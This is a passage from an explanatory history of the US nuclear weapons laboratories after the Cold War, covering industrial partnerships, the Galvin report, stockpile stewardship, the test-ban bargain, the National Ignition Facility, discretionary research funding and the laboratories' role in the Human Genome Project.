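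The analysts did not think, though, that partnerships could become the laboratories' central purpose. Companies were interested in the laboratories' expertise in computing, advanced materials and precision manufacturing, which decades of public spending, particularly on weapons, had built up. If partnerships replaced the weapons work, the laboratories would use up that expertise without adding much to it. They would need another large public mission to replenish it, and the analysts doubted that any would attract as much money for as long as nuclear weapons had.

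The study therefore suggested that the government first decide what it wanted, such as cars that pollute less, and then pay whichever laboratories, universities or companies could do the work best. This was awkward for the laboratories because they might lose the work to others. It also answered the suspicion, which the analysts acknowledged, that people who proposed new missions were mainly trying to save the laboratories.

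Senior laboratory officials also had doubts. They feared that a mission as vague as "economic competitiveness" would scatter the laboratories' efforts and turn them into "job shops" for industry, doing whatever small tasks companies brought in. The American Prospect had made the same point in stronger terms, predicting that short-term work for companies would burn out and disperse the laboratories' best people.

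### The Galvin report

Hazel O'Leary, Clinton's first energy secretary, appointed a task force in 1994 to propose alternative futures for all of DOE's laboratories. Robert Galvin, a former head of the electronics company Motorola, chaired it. Most of its 23 members were business executives or academic scientists. Its report, the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories*, came out on 1 February 1995 after ten months of work.

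The panel doubted that the laboratories could do nearly as much as they and DOE seemed to believe. The American Institute of Physics summary, *Galvin Task Force Issues Report on DOE National Laboratories* (1995), quotes the panel's remark that the laboratories saw themselves in "an extraordinarily broad role". The panel advised them to stop searching for new kinds of mission and to concentrate on weapons, energy, the environment and basic science. According to Physics Today, it also opposed the administration's plan to push them into industrial partnerships. The panel judged the existing work with industry unfocused and without a firm basis in policy, and it asked for stricter technical reviews of CRADAs. Its objection was similar to the officials' own fear that the laboratories would become job shops.

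The panel proposed shrinking Livermore's weapons work but closing neither laboratory. Livermore supported only four of the eleven weapon designs then in the stockpile. Over five years it would transfer its work on nuclear materials to Los Alamos, and it would give up direct responsibility for its warheads as policy on testing allowed. It would keep enough designers to check Los Alamos's work for several years, but the panel did not accept that the need for checking justified keeping two design laboratories indefinitely. Edward Teller told a congressional hearing that competition between the two was still necessary for national security. The Christian Science Monitor's *Giving US National Labs A Better Knack for Business* reported that he thought the government should save money by interfering less.

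The panel agreed with him about interference. Many laboratories had to submit budget documents to more than a hundred offices, and at least twelve layers of management separated the head of DOE's weapons programme from a bench scientist. The panel proposed moving the laboratories into a government-owned corporation. DOE would become a customer that paid for results and let the laboratories decide how to achieve them, according to Yarris (1995), in *Galvin Task Force releases findings on DOE's national laboratories*. APS News' *Galvin Commission Proposes "Bold" Alternative for DOE Labs* (1995) reported that Galvin preferred to call the idea "bold" rather than radical.

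The government adopted little of this. DOE still owns the laboratories, contractors still run them, and Livermore still designs warheads. In September 1995 Clinton announced that the country needed all three weapons laboratories. The panel had also supported building the National Ignition Facility, with some misgivings, and the government did build it at Livermore. Congress then went further against the partnerships than the panel had suggested.

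### Why the partnerships shrank

The figures below add up the laboratory data for Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia in GAO's 2002 audit. Company cash excludes the work that companies did themselves.

| Fiscal year | Active CRADAs | DOE money ($ million) | Company cash to the laboratories ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 105 | 16 | 11 |
| 1993 | 238 | 70 | 6 |
| 1994 | 415 | 138 | 13 |
| 1995 | 576 | 194 | 15 |
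| 1996 | 570 | 159 | 16 |
| 1997 | 434 | 79 | 42 |
| 1999 | 348 | 62 | 64 |
| 2001 | 298 | 21 | 51 |

Most of DOE's contribution came from money that Congress reserved for partnerships. For the weapons laboratories and plants, this fund grew from $19 million in 1991 to $214 million in 1995. Republicans, many of whom regarded such programmes as subsidies for business, took control of Congress in January 1995. The fund fell to $100 million in 1996 and to nothing by 2001. On Congress's instructions, DOE also closed its central office for technology transfer in March 1996.

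Congress expected research managers to keep supporting useful partnerships from their ordinary budgets. They mostly did not, because they doubted that the projects would help with stockpile stewardship, which was by then bringing money back to the laboratories. But the number of CRADAs at the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in Colorado rose from 14 in 1996 to 21 in 2001. The laboratory's sponsor in DOE had always worked with industry and paid for CRADAs out of its normal research money.

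Companies that had expected to pay half now had to pay for everything or lose the project. Small firms often couldn't afford to, especially because DOE usually wanted about 90 days' costs in advance. Some companies that could pay switched to work-for-others contracts, which normally let them keep any inventions.

The laboratories also had little evidence to offer Congress in defence of the partnerships. The DOE Inspector General's *Audit of Administration of Cooperative Research and Development Agreements* (1995) examined Los Alamos, Livermore and Oak Ridge and found that none had an effective way to measure the overall success of its programme. In three years DOE's laboratories had signed agreements worth $1.3 billion, of which DOE's share was 44 percent. But the agreements contained no provision for checking the value that companies put on their own contributions, so the companies' 56 percent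 share may have been overstated.

The best-known agreement came after the cuts. In the early 1990s scientists at Livermore and Sandia were developing extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses very short-wavelength light to print finer circuits on computer chips. DOE's money for the project ran out in 1996. Intel then formed a consortium with the chip makers AMD and Motorola, and in 1997 the consortium signed a CRADA with the two laboratories and Lawrence Berkeley, a civilian DOE laboratory. The companies agreed to pay about $250 million over three years, or roughly $83 million a year, whereas DOE had spent an average of about $336,000 a year on each agreement at the weapons laboratories at the height of the subsidised programme. The consortium probably accounts for much of the rise in cash from companies in the late 1990s.

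The laboratories completed a full-scale prototype in 2001. ASML of the Netherlands, which had joined the project in 1999, took almost two more decades to turn the technology into a machine for mass production. Critics had warned that foreign equipment makers would benefit from the agreement. ASML is now the only maker of these machines, and the most advanced chips, including those that run AI, depend on them. The project was a technical success, but it did not give the United States the new manufacturing industry that supporters of CRADAs had hoped for.

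### What the directors did when their budgets were in danger

The laboratories' behaviour in the 1980s suggests that they turned to industry because they needed to. In 1980 Congress passed its first law urging federal laboratories to share technology, and it later strengthened the law several times. The weapons laboratories took fairly little notice while Reagan's military build-up was bringing them money, although Sandia gave free advice to hundreds of industrial visitors a month. In 1989 all of DOE's laboratories, with about $5 billion in funding, earned about $900,000 from licensing their inventions. The weapons laboratories became enthusiastic when the weapons work seemed to be ending, which the Office of Technology Assessment thought quite natural.

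The order of events fits compliance with Washington better than a search for missions by the laboratories' directors, because Congress asked for partnerships before the laboratories showed much interest in them. The laboratories gained the authority to sign CRADAs in 1989 and money reserved for them in 1991, just as the Cold War ended, so the directors may simply have been responding to a new law and a new budget. They were not just obeying Clinton, since the three laboratories already had 105 agreements in the fiscal year that ended a month before his election. Bush had begun his own campaign to bring companies into federal laboratories in February 1992.

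In the same summer that Hecker predicted a smaller need for defence work, Los Alamos was lobbying Congress to fund nuclear tests, according to Mello and Oberteuffer. They also calculated that about 90 percent of the construction in the laboratory's latest five-year plan was for weapons. Bush also opposed a halt to testing, so the lobbying did not defy him. But Hecker had no need to ask for more weapons work if he only wanted to carry out the new policy on industry. Mello and Oberteuffer thought that this attempt to have both was "almost certain to fail", but it succeeded, mainly because weapons funding recovered.

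GAO's 1994 audit contains the plainest statements of motive, though they come from officials rather than directors. Its findings suggest that helping American industry was not the only aim. DOE officials said they favoured large agreements involving several laboratories and companies partly because these might show a continuing need for the laboratories. They sometimes used a CRADA to keep experts in a field whose budget had fallen. At the laboratories, officials in charge of industry partnerships quietly warned researchers not to tell colleagues at other DOE laboratories too much, for fear of losing the next competition.

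Livermore was under the most pressure. Its budget was falling twice as fast as those of other laboratories in 1994, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Learning to Live Without the Bomb*. George Craig, a weapons physicist there for 20 years, was ordered either to find a project that did not involve nuclear weapons or to leave, and was trying to get into biomedicine. The laboratory was also looking for business in law enforcement, environmental cleanup and genetics. It had more than a hundred agreements with companies, but they occupied only about 5 percent of its staff. At their peak in 1995, DOE's payments for CRADAs were about 5 percent of the three laboratories' combined budgets. Partnerships could keep some specialists employed and make the laboratories look useful, but they could not have replaced the weapons programme.

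Senior officials' fear that the laboratories would become job shops is the best evidence that they cared about the kind of work they did and not just about the money. Yet they kept signing agreements while Congress paid for them. GAO's 2001 audit, *Technology Transfer*, found that once the reserved money ended, the weapons laboratories ended many projects early or asked the companies to pay in full. Sandia terminated 18 in fiscal 2000 for lack of funds. Managers were sorry to lose the agreements, partly because they had helped the laboratories recruit and keep experienced staff.

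The accounts of these years describe no director who regularly refused money or gave up facilities, although a quiet refusal would leave little record. The premise therefore passes its hardest test in a modest form: directors tried to keep their laboratories intact, preferred weapons work when they could get it, and took other work when someone would pay for it. Congress decided how much of that other work they did and when it ended.

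## Stockpile stewardship: confidence in warheads without testing them

Research managers let the industrial partnerships lapse partly because stockpile stewardship was bringing money back to the laboratories. The official product of stewardship is the opinion that the three directors give the president each year on whether the warheads are safe and will work, and whether the country needs a nuclear test to be sure. For its first decade or so the programme did not struggle for money, as it should have if sponsors pay more readily for speed and new capability than for assurance.

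### How the programme works

A modern warhead explodes in two stages. In the primary, conventional explosives crush a plutonium pit until a chain reaction starts. X-rays from the primary then set off the secondary, which is thermonuclear. Until 1992 designers could explode a device underground to see whether both stages worked. Since then the average age of the warheads has risen by about a year every year, according to the physicist Schwitters.

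The work starts with surveillance. Every year technicians take a sample of warheads out of service, dismantle them and look for corrosion, cracks and anything else that differs from the design. Engineers can test many of the electrical and mechanical parts by running them, but not the nuclear explosive, so scientists study it piece by piece.

At Los Alamos, a machine called DARHT takes X-ray pictures of full-scale implosions in which a substitute material replaces the weapons plutonium. In Nevada, scientists conduct "subcritical" experiments, which use real plutonium but too little to sustain a chain reaction. Large lasers and the Z machine at Sandia briefly expose very small samples to some of the conditions inside a nuclear explosion.

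Computer codes then combine the results into a simulation of the whole weapon, and scientists check the codes against the records of more than a thousand old tests. Miller (2025), in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, describes how much the codes have improved. In the testing years, designers often had to adjust a code separately for different tests of the same family of weapons. Now a code can match a broad class of warheads with little adjustment, though no single approach explains every test on record. Scientists have also solved a problem dating from the 1960s, when simulations of past tests began to show apparent violations of conservation of energy. Finding the cause took decades of better theory, codes and experiments. Most of the other successes Miller has in mind are secret. He directed Livermore from 2006 to 2012 and was earlier responsible for building its giant laser,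 so he is defending his own work.

When a part has aged too much, the factories replace it in what NNSA calls a life extension programme. The first refurbished warhead, a W87 for a land-based missile, was ready in February 1999. Tarter (1999), then Livermore's director, told senators in *Stockpile Stewardship and a Comprehensive Test Ban* that each of these programmes was turning out to need more work than planned.

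The annual assessment draws on all of this. The team responsible for each warhead presents its evidence to its director. A team from the other design laboratory does its own calculations and gives a second opinion, and an internal "red team" looks for mistakes. The three directors then send their conclusions to the president through the secretaries of energy and defence. The head of US Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear forces, takes advice from a separate panel and sends his own assessment. The directors and the commander must each say whether a nuclear test is necessary. In November 2025, Miller reported that a test was still unnecessary.

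He insists that these letters are expert judgement, not proof, and that the same was true when the laboratories could test. The United States never tested any weapon often enough to draw statistical conclusions, and it rarely tested one the way it would be used. Instruments outside the device also revealed little about what was happening inside it.

### Margins and uncertainties

Since 2001 the laboratories have organised much of their evidence with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. It resembles the safety factor engineers use when they build a bridge to hold more than the heaviest expected load. In 2006 Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review the method.

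Scientists first list the performance gates, the points in the explosion where some quantity has to exceed a threshold. At each gate, the margin, *M*, is the distance between the expected value and the threshold. The uncertainty, *U*, is the sum of the possible errors in those two values. The higher the ratio *M*/*U*, the more confident scientists can be that the weapon will pass the gate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a primary must deliver 100 units of energy to set off the secondary, and that scientists could be wrong about this threshold by 10 units. They expect the primary to deliver 150 units, give or take 15.

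*M* = 150 − 100 = 50

*U* = 15 + 10 = 25

*M*/*U* = 2

In the worst case the scientists find credible, the primary delivers 135 units and the secondary needs 110, so the weapon still works. Whenever the ratio is above 1, the primary delivers more than the secondary needs, even in the worst case.

After the warhead has aged for twenty years, the expected energy has fallen to 140 units, and the possible error in it has grown to 20 because nobody has ever tested a primary that old. The margin is now 40 and the total uncertainty is 30, so the ratio has dropped to about 1.3. The laboratory could change the weapon to increase the margin, or do experiments to reduce the uncertainty. If experiments reduced the total uncertainty to 20, the ratio would return to 2 without any change to the warhead.

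This makes confidence in the warheads easier to demonstrate to a budget committee, because a director can show a ratio that has risen from 1.3 to 2 and name the experiments responsible. The Academies thought the method could help explain the weapons' condition to Congress, and the laboratories were already using it to choose which research to fund. There will always be more projects to propose under this method, because *U* never reaches zero.

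The National Academies called the method "sound and valuable" and recommended wider use. But they found that the laboratories had not identified all the gates, did not document their work well enough and used the same terms in different ways.

The most basic disagreement was about *U*. According to the National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, the laboratories had no common rule for whether an uncertainty meant one standard deviation, the usual statistical measure of spread, or two. In the first example above, where the ratio is 2, the chance of failure can be calculated if the two errors are assumed to be independent and to follow the normal bell curve. It is about one in 360 if the figures of 15 and 10 are each one standard deviation, but about one in 70 million if they are each two.

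A single ratio can also hide the difference between random variation and ignorance. The Academies imagined a weapon of which one in ten fails because of loose manufacturing, so a commander who fires two has a 99 percent chance that at least one will work. They then imagined a weapon whose copies are all identical, with a 10 percent chance that the scientists have misunderstood a material and every copy will fail. Firing two of these still leaves a 10 percent chance that neither will work.

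The codes left out some physical processes and treated others crudely, and even the best computers could not run the most accurate models in enough detail. The laboratories had concentrated on changing a code's inputs and seeing how much the results changed, which reveals little about errors in the code itself. Only experiments can reveal those errors, and there were few relevant nuclear tests. When scientists simulate something untested, they have to judge whether it is similar enough to something that has been tested.

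### The test-ban bargain

In May 1993 a laboratory director offered to look after the stockpile without tests in return for the same resources as before. On 3 July Clinton extended the testing moratorium and promised to find other ways to maintain confidence in the weapons. Congress then ordered a stewardship programme meant to preserve both the stockpile and the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons, including the weapons scientists' skills.

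Victor Reis, the DOE official in charge, asked each laboratory for a senior weapons designer and a senior scientist and took them away to work out a plan. Interviewed in *The architect of stockpile stewardship* (Spivey, 2020), he recalled that the laboratories had traditionally opposed a test ban. He thought they were sceptical about stewardship but willing to try "if resources were available".

The plan gave each laboratory a supercomputer and a major project: the National Ignition Facility for Livermore, DARHT for Los Alamos and a microelectronics complex for Sandia. *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016) reports that the team expected to need $4 billion to $5 billion a year for ten years. It compares this to the cost of the old testing programme and admits that there would be no "peace dividend". The comparison only makes sense for the weapons programme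 as a whole, since Miller puts the 1985 budget for testing alone at $548 million.

Clinton still had to decide how strict a ban to seek. The Pentagon wanted to keep the right to conduct nuclear tests with yields of up to 500 tonnes of TNT, according to The Independent. On 4 August 1995 the Senate voted 56 to 44 to fund small tests, according to *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation attacking the ban. A week later Clinton chose a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. He said in his *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations* (1995) that the energy secretary and the laboratory directors had assured him that stewardship could maintain confidence in the warheads without nuclear tests.

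He attached conditions, known as safeguards. The government would pay for stewardship and for modern laboratories that could attract good staff. If the two secretaries could no longer certify a crucial type of weapon, he would be prepared to leave the treaty and test. He also announced a yearly certification. Reis traced this to General John Shalikashvili, the country's most senior military officer. Shalikashvili had asked the directors in person whether they could manage without tests, and he thought somebody should ask them again every year.

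Clinton soon made the laboratories a more general promise. On 25 September, in *Statement on the Future of Federal Laboratories*, Clinton (1995) called the "continued vitality" of all three essential and said that stewardship would need stable funding. Less than eight months earlier, the Galvin panel had proposed moving much of Livermore's weapons work to Los Alamos. Livermore kept the work. Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, explained that "our major customer", the Department of Defense, had wanted someone other than Los Alamos to review the weapons, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

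The directors supported the treaty in public. The State Department's International Information Programs quoted Tarter telling Clinton in February 1998 that he and his colleagues were confident of maintaining the deterrent without testing. He was more guarded before the Senate in October 1999, testifying that stewardship had an "excellent chance" of success if the government supported it strongly, but was "not a sure thing". Each year Congress had provided less than the programme requested, and the scientists who had worked on nuclear tests would soon retire. Henry Kissinger and two other former senior officials wrote to the Senate that nobody had yet made the scientific case for managing without tests in the long term.

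The Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October by 51 votes to 48, and ratification needed two-thirds in favour. The Los Alamos Study Group accuses the laboratories of reneging on the deal. Tarter's testimony does not really support this, because he said he had reached the same conclusion at earlier hearings and still thought the programme would probably work. But his doubts helped the treaty's opponents, and he proposed faster progress and steadier funding as the remedy. The United States still observed the moratorium, and the laboratories kept the programme.

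### The National Ignition Facility

Livermore's laser was the most expensive of the promised facilities. Its 192 beams heat a small container, which gives off X-rays that crush a capsule of hydrogen fuel until the hydrogen fuses. The laboratory defines ignition as fusion that releases more energy than the laser delivers.

Mello (1996), in *Livermore National Laboratory*, put the cost of designing and building the National Ignition Facility at $1.2 billion and cited a DOE estimate of $4.5 billion over its lifetime. By 1999 Tarter was telling senators that the laser was late and would cost more than planned. It opened in 2009, having cost about $3.5 billion to build. In 1997 a National Academy of Sciences committee had reported that ignition appeared likely, although, according to Miller, its members privately put the chances at 50/50. Livermore aimed to achieve ignition by the end of September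 2012 but failed.

The best codes available when Livermore planned the laser had suggested that ignition was feasible. Reis and colleagues explain that small flaws distorted the implosions far more than physicists had expected. Even the plastic membrane that held the capsule in place, about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick, had a noticeable effect. This weakened the case for trusting simulations, as the stewardship programme was asking the country to do. It does not show that the warhead codes were equally wrong, because designers could check those against real explosions of similar weapons, whereas nobody had ever ignited a capsule with a laser.

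Livermore succeeded in December 2022, ten years late, with a shot that released 3.15 megajoules, according to Gizmodo's *Record-Breaking Fusion Lab More Than Doubles Its 2022 Energy Breakthrough*. A shot on 7 April 2025 set the current record of 8.6 megajoules. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Record-Breaking Fusion Experiments* (2026) gives the laser energy as 2.08 megajoules, so the target released 4.13 times the energy it received. This ratio excludes the much larger amount of electricity the laser uses. The record still stood in March 2026, according to Evangelista's *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities*.

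In April NNSA (2026) approved plans to raise the laser's regular peak energy from 2.2 to 2.6 megajoules, and Livermore hopes the upgrade will eventually produce fusion yields of 30 megajoules or more. Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, told users in February that damage to the optics had forced the facility to limit the laser's energy temporarily.

Some of the laser's work for the weapons programme does not depend on record yields. *LNLL Holds Nuclear Weapon Stress Test at NIF* (2025) describes an experiment in which scientists exposed weapons-grade plutonium to a burst of neutrons like one it might meet from an enemy's missile defences. Such experiments help engineers modernise warheads and give assurance that the warheads will reach their targets.

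### Did the laboratories design the programme to keep themselves funded?

In 1996 Greg Mello of the Los Alamos Study Group argued that stewardship mostly provided "sinecures" for weapons scientists and kept them ready to design new weapons when politics allowed. He proposed "curatorship" instead, in which factories would replace worn parts with identical ones and small teams of scientists would look after the records. In his view this would be enough because the country had already thoroughly tested its warheads. He thought curatorship and cuts elsewhere in the weapons complex would together save about $2 billion a year.

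He particularly disliked the laser. Its main use for the stockpile was studying secondaries, which had hardly ever given trouble and could be remade cheaply in factories. He quoted a Los Alamos weapons manager who had told the *Denver Post* that "we have to scare the politicians into doing the right thing".

A similar charge now comes from the other side of politics. Mark Schneider, a defence analyst who wants the United States to resume testing, wrote in 2025 that the laboratories had developed "vested interests" in stewardship and that certification had become partly political. He argued that the cost of running the laser for a year would pay for enough testing to keep the stockpile safe and effective.

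Miller answers the point about cost convincingly. The laser costs about $400 million a year to run, while the 1985 testing budget was about $1.65 billion in today's money, and testing would probably cost more now. His reply about vested interests is weaker. He describes the layers of review in the annual assessment, but most of the reviewers work for the laboratories and depend on the same programme. He seems to recognise this problem, since he names overconfidence as the main risk at the laboratories and recommends a compulsory outside review with access to the secret evidence, which he says he has not seen since 1999.

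Both sides see the laser as a way to staff the laboratories. Mello complained that its real purpose was to keep scientists, and Miller praises it for attracting and training them. One of Clinton's safeguards openly promised laboratories that would attract and keep scientists. The two sides disagree about whether the country needed so many scientists to look after weapons that already worked.

The best evidence on that question comes from plutonium. When stewardship began, people had been making the metal for only about 50 years, and nobody knew how it would behave as it got older. Plutonium produces helium as it decays, and many experts expected the gas to collect into voids that would weaken the pits. Los Alamos and Livermore examined old pits and made artificially aged plutonium by adding a form that decays much faster. They found helium bubbles but no voids. In 2006 the laboratories estimated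 that most pits in most types of weapon would last at least 85 years. The JASON scientists reviewed the work and thought most types would last more than a century.

This finding was inconvenient for organisations that wanted work, because deteriorating pits would have been a strong argument for a new factory and new warheads. It therefore counts in favour of the scientists' honesty. It also suggests that Mello was largely right about how durable the weapons were, although he could not have known this about plutonium in 1996. The research was necessary, but most of it required metallurgists and old pits rather than a stadium-sized laser. Reis and colleagues add that scientists still lacked complete data on how aged plutonium behaves when explosives crush it, and in 2019 JASON urged the government to start making pits again as soon as it could.

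The laboratories and NNSA soon made another argument for new warheads. They said that each refurbishment changed a weapon slightly, and that the changes would gradually take it further from the tested design. NNSA proposed a Reliable Replacement Warhead, which would be easier to make and maintain and would have larger margins. Designers could achieve this by giving up the old requirement for the greatest possible yield from the least possible weight. Los Alamos and Livermore competed to design it, each with Sandia as a partner, and Livermore won in 2007.

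Congress refused to fund the Reliable Replacement Warhead (RRW) for fiscal 2008. It wanted the administration to work out a nuclear strategy before deciding what weapons the strategy required. JASON had also found gaps in the plans for certifying the warhead without a test. The National Academies' *QMU and the RRW Program* concluded that scientists could in principle certify a new warhead if it was close enough to designs that the country had already tested. But the laboratories had no agreed way to measure closeness, and their planned experiments left little room for anything to go wrong.

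Congress said no, and the laboratories went on certifying the old weapons. This counts against Mello's claim that the directors could blackmail the government with their letters, since this was the time to do it. In 2010 ten former directors objected to a new policy of reusing old components wherever possible. *Lab directors assure Congress that warhead program will work* (Kramer, 2010) reports that the serving directors told senators that July that they could work with the policy. By then the administration had proposed a large increase in the laboratories' funding, which may have made the policy easier to accept.

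The critics' charge is therefore partly right. People from the laboratories planned the programme, gave each laboratory a large project and chose a much more expensive approach than curatorship. But the plutonium research produced a result that did not suit the laboratories, and they could not make Congress buy a new warhead.

### What Congress paid for

Sponsors do not always prefer speed and capability to assurance. Congress spent billions of dollars a year on stockpile stewardship, a programme whose stated purpose was confidence in the warheads, although the circumstances were unusual.

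The directors had to give an opinion every year, and since a bad one could have led the country to leave a treaty, money for research was a small expense by comparison. Their evidence also went to one powerful customer, the Department of Defense, which could not get it elsewhere. Most important, Clinton needed the directors' support for a test ban, and they would not give it without the programme. A similar bargain was struck over New START in 2010. By 2012 members of Congress were accusing the Obama administration of breaking its side of that bargain, partly because it had postponed a $3.7 billion plutonium building at Los Alamos, according to Physics Today's *Lab directors, lawmakers worry about delays to weapons program* (2012).

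Funding was less reliable between these bargains. The National Academies' *Research Base and Evolution of the Mission* found that stewardship had steadied the laboratories' budgets for only a few years before they began to decline again. From 2006 to 2010, DOE's funding for the three laboratories fell by more than $300 million, or about 7.5 percent, before adjusting for inflation. The directors still had to sign their letters every year, but this legal duty alone was not enough to protect the budget.

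Large facilities helped because they gave politicians something to defend, which a smaller value of *U* probably would not have done. In 2014, 17 members of Congress wrote to Obama asking for strong funding for the laser. The Exchange Monitor's *Lawmakers Push Obama for Natl Ignition Facility Funding* noted that all but one were from California.

Besides assurance about the warheads, the facilities gave the government some of the world's fastest supercomputers and the first laboratory to achieve fusion ignition. The government also kept a staff who could design new weapons or resume testing, and it showed other countries that American weapons scientists were still competent. Reis and colleagues list that demonstration among the programme's original aims.

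The laser's treatment after it missed its deadline shows how much these extras mattered. Livermore's then director, Penrose Albright, told Congress that the laser was still doing many experiments for the stockpile. But AIP reported that the administration's fiscal 2014 request would have cut its operating budget by $80 million, or nearly a quarter. If the government had been paying only for confidence in the warheads, missing a fusion goal should not have mattered much. The cut may also have reflected general pressure on budgets that year, but it is consistent with the government paying for ignition as well.

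The premise holds in a narrower form. Sponsors will pay a great deal for assurance when they need a signature they cannot get elsewhere, but they valued it much less when it came without impressive new machines. When Congress rejected the replacement warhead, for example, it created Advanced Certification, a $15 million programme to address the gaps JASON had found in the certification process.

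## Energy, climate, biology and work for other agencies

As stewardship funding declined, laboratory leaders gradually concluded that weapons money alone would not pay for as many scientists and engineers as they thought the country needed. According to the National Academies, they responded by expanding their existing work applying weapons skills to other agencies' problems. They also had smaller ventures in biology, climate and energy. If the weapons mission could not support the laboratories, this other work should have been large and steady enough to help support them.

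### Seed money, competitions and contracts

A new mission often begins with money the laboratory director controls. Under laboratory directed research and development (LDRD), a laboratory adds a charge to nearly all its work and spends the proceeds on projects its own scientists propose. The Atomic Energy Commission allowed similar spending from the start, and the programme took its present name in 1991. DOE hoped the programme would help the laboratories keep good scientists while weapons work was shrinking.

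Scientists compete for the money, reviewers from inside and outside the laboratory judge the proposals, and DOE approves each project. A director may use the money to start a new mission, but not to make up funding for a programme that Congress or DOE has limited.

In 2014 Congress ordered a review of all 17 DOE laboratories. The resulting *Executive Report* (2015), by the Commission to Review the Effectiveness of the National Energy Laboratories, shows how rule changes had reduced these funds. Before 2006 a laboratory could collect up to 6 percent of its research budget, and the projects paid no overhead, so each $1 million could provide $60,000 of new research. Congress then raised the limit to 8 percent but made the projects pay overhead, which cut the sum to about $44,000 at a laboratory with an 80 percent overhead rate. When the limit returned to 6 percent in 2014, with overhead still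 charged, the sum fell to about $33,000.

The U.S. Code now requires the Department of Energy (DOE) to let each weapons laboratory spend between 5 and 7 percent of its national security funds on laboratory-directed research and development (LDRD). The three laboratories spent $669 million on LDRD in 2025, two-thirds of the total for all DOE laboratories, according to DOE's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026).

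Much of this LDRD money helps maintain the staff. In 2013 it supported 52 percent of the three laboratories' postdoctoral researchers (551 of 1,059), compared with 12 percent at Oak Ridge. New recruits can wait a year or more for a security clearance, and LDRD gives them unclassified work in the meantime. LDRD also replaced older discretionary money. In 1977 Livermore spent more than 8 percent of its budget on weapons research not tied to a particular project, but by 1997 that funding had ended.

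Some directors did use LDRD to enter new fields. Sandia's move into biology is a fairly clear case of a laboratory preparing for a mission before it had a sponsor. In the 1990s Sandia's leaders decided that biology would matter to national security and began hiring and training people for it. By 2015 its biology-related work brought in $50 million to $60 million a year, according to the commission's *Technical Chapters and Appendices* (2015).

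LDRD could also reduce the need for weapons work. At Livermore it paid for better ways to compare old and new plutonium, which helped show that pits last longer than expected. The finding contributed to the government's decision to abandon a pit factory that would have cost between $4 billion and $10 billion.

Once a laboratory has some expertise, it can compete for money from DOE's Office of Science, which funds basic research and chooses among proposals with help from independent scientists. Lawrence Berkeley, a civilian laboratory, spent $484,000 of LDRD money on early work that led to a $250 million bioenergy institute. The weapons laboratories are expensive competitors. In 2014 their overhead averaged 85 percent of direct costs, against 58 percent at DOE's other laboratories. At those rates, research with $100,000 in direct costs would have cost a sponsor $185,000 at a weapons laboratory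 and $158,000 at one of the others. The commission thought the gap was understandable because nuclear and secret work costs more.

Work for others is a simpler arrangement, in which another agency or a company orders work and pays for staff time, materials, a share of overhead, and a 3 percent administrative charge.

### How outside work pays for shared costs

Suppose a laboratory spends $400 million a year on shared costs: guards, buildings, networks and managers. Its weapons programme has direct costs of $500 million. The laboratory then takes on outside work with direct costs of $125 million, and the shared costs stay the same. These figures are invented.

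| | Weapons work only | With outside work |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cost of weapons work | 500 | 500 |
| Direct cost of outside work | 0 | 125 |
| Shared costs | 400 | 400 |
| Overhead rate | 80% | 64% |
| Weapons programme pays | 900 | 820 |
| Outside customers pay | 0 | 205 |

The weapons programme gets the same work for $80 million less. If the customers leave, the programme must pay that $80 million itself or the laboratory must cut its shared costs. In practice, shared costs rise somewhat as a laboratory takes on more work, so the saving would be smaller.

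Outside work helps laboratories keep staff in much the same way. A laboratory might need ten specialists in radiation-resistant electronics when designing a warhead, but have weapons money for only six between designs. If a satellite project pays for the other four, they will still be there when work on the next warhead begins. The National Academies considered this one of the main benefits of outside work.

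The customers also help pay for LDRD. If Sandia's customers paid the same rate as DOE in 2025, they provided about $77 million. According to the Department of Energy's *Legislative History*, in 2003 a House committee complained about this "tax" on other agencies. DOE made customers sign a statement that the research benefited them and was consistent with the laws that funded them. The committee's investigators found that only just over half of customers could reliably make that statement, but that most signed because they saw no real alternative.

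The weapons programme can also subsidise outside customers, who do not pay for major equipment or buildings and so use facilities that it bought. Mello claims that DOE has at times spread the overhead from outside work across its own programmes. Nobody seems to have worked out whether this subsidy is larger than the one in the other direction.

### Biology and the Human Genome Project

The Department of Energy's (DOE) genetics research began after the atomic bomb, when Congress told the department's predecessors to study how radiation damages genes and whether the damage passes to later generations. By the 1980s Los Alamos had built GenBank, a database of DNA sequences. Los Alamos and Livermore could also sort human chromosomes by marking them with fluorescent dye, which let scientists divide the genome into 24 more manageable parts, according to the department's *History of the DOE Human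 Genome Program*.

In March 1986 DOE and Los Alamos sponsored a workshop in Santa Fe on whether to sequence the whole human genome. A year later a DOE advisory committee recommended a large programme lasting many years. The covering letter of its *Report on the Human Genome Initiative* (1987) was on the letterhead of Livermore's biomedical division, which suggests that the laboratories helped to initiate the project.

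Many biologists disliked the plan to sequence the human genome. According to *Notes from a Revolution* in Issues in Science and Technology, the Nobel laureate David Baltimore thought the job would take 100 years, and the geneticist David Botstein warned, only half seriously, against "mindless big science". Baltimore's estimate was reasonable for the technology of 1985, but sequencing improved so fast that the work took about 15 years.

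In *The Human Genome Project*, Cook-Deegan (1991) considered the creation of separate budgets for the project pivotal. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government sponsor of medical research, began planning its own programme in 1987, and the joint project formally started in October 1990. Livermore mapped chromosome 19 and Los Alamos chromosome 16. DOE concentrated on technology and computing and left most questions about disease to NIH-funded scientists.

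The project succeeded, but the weapons laboratories did not keep most of what they had started. GenBank moved to the National Library of Medicine. In 1997 DOE combined the genome centres at Livermore, Los Alamos and Berkeley into one institute, which Berkeley now runs.

A need for money does not explain the timing, because Reagan's military build-up was still increasing the laboratories' budgets in 1986. Los Alamos and Livermore had useful machines, DOE had a long-standing duty to study genetic damage, and ambitious people in both places saw an opportunity.

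### Climate models

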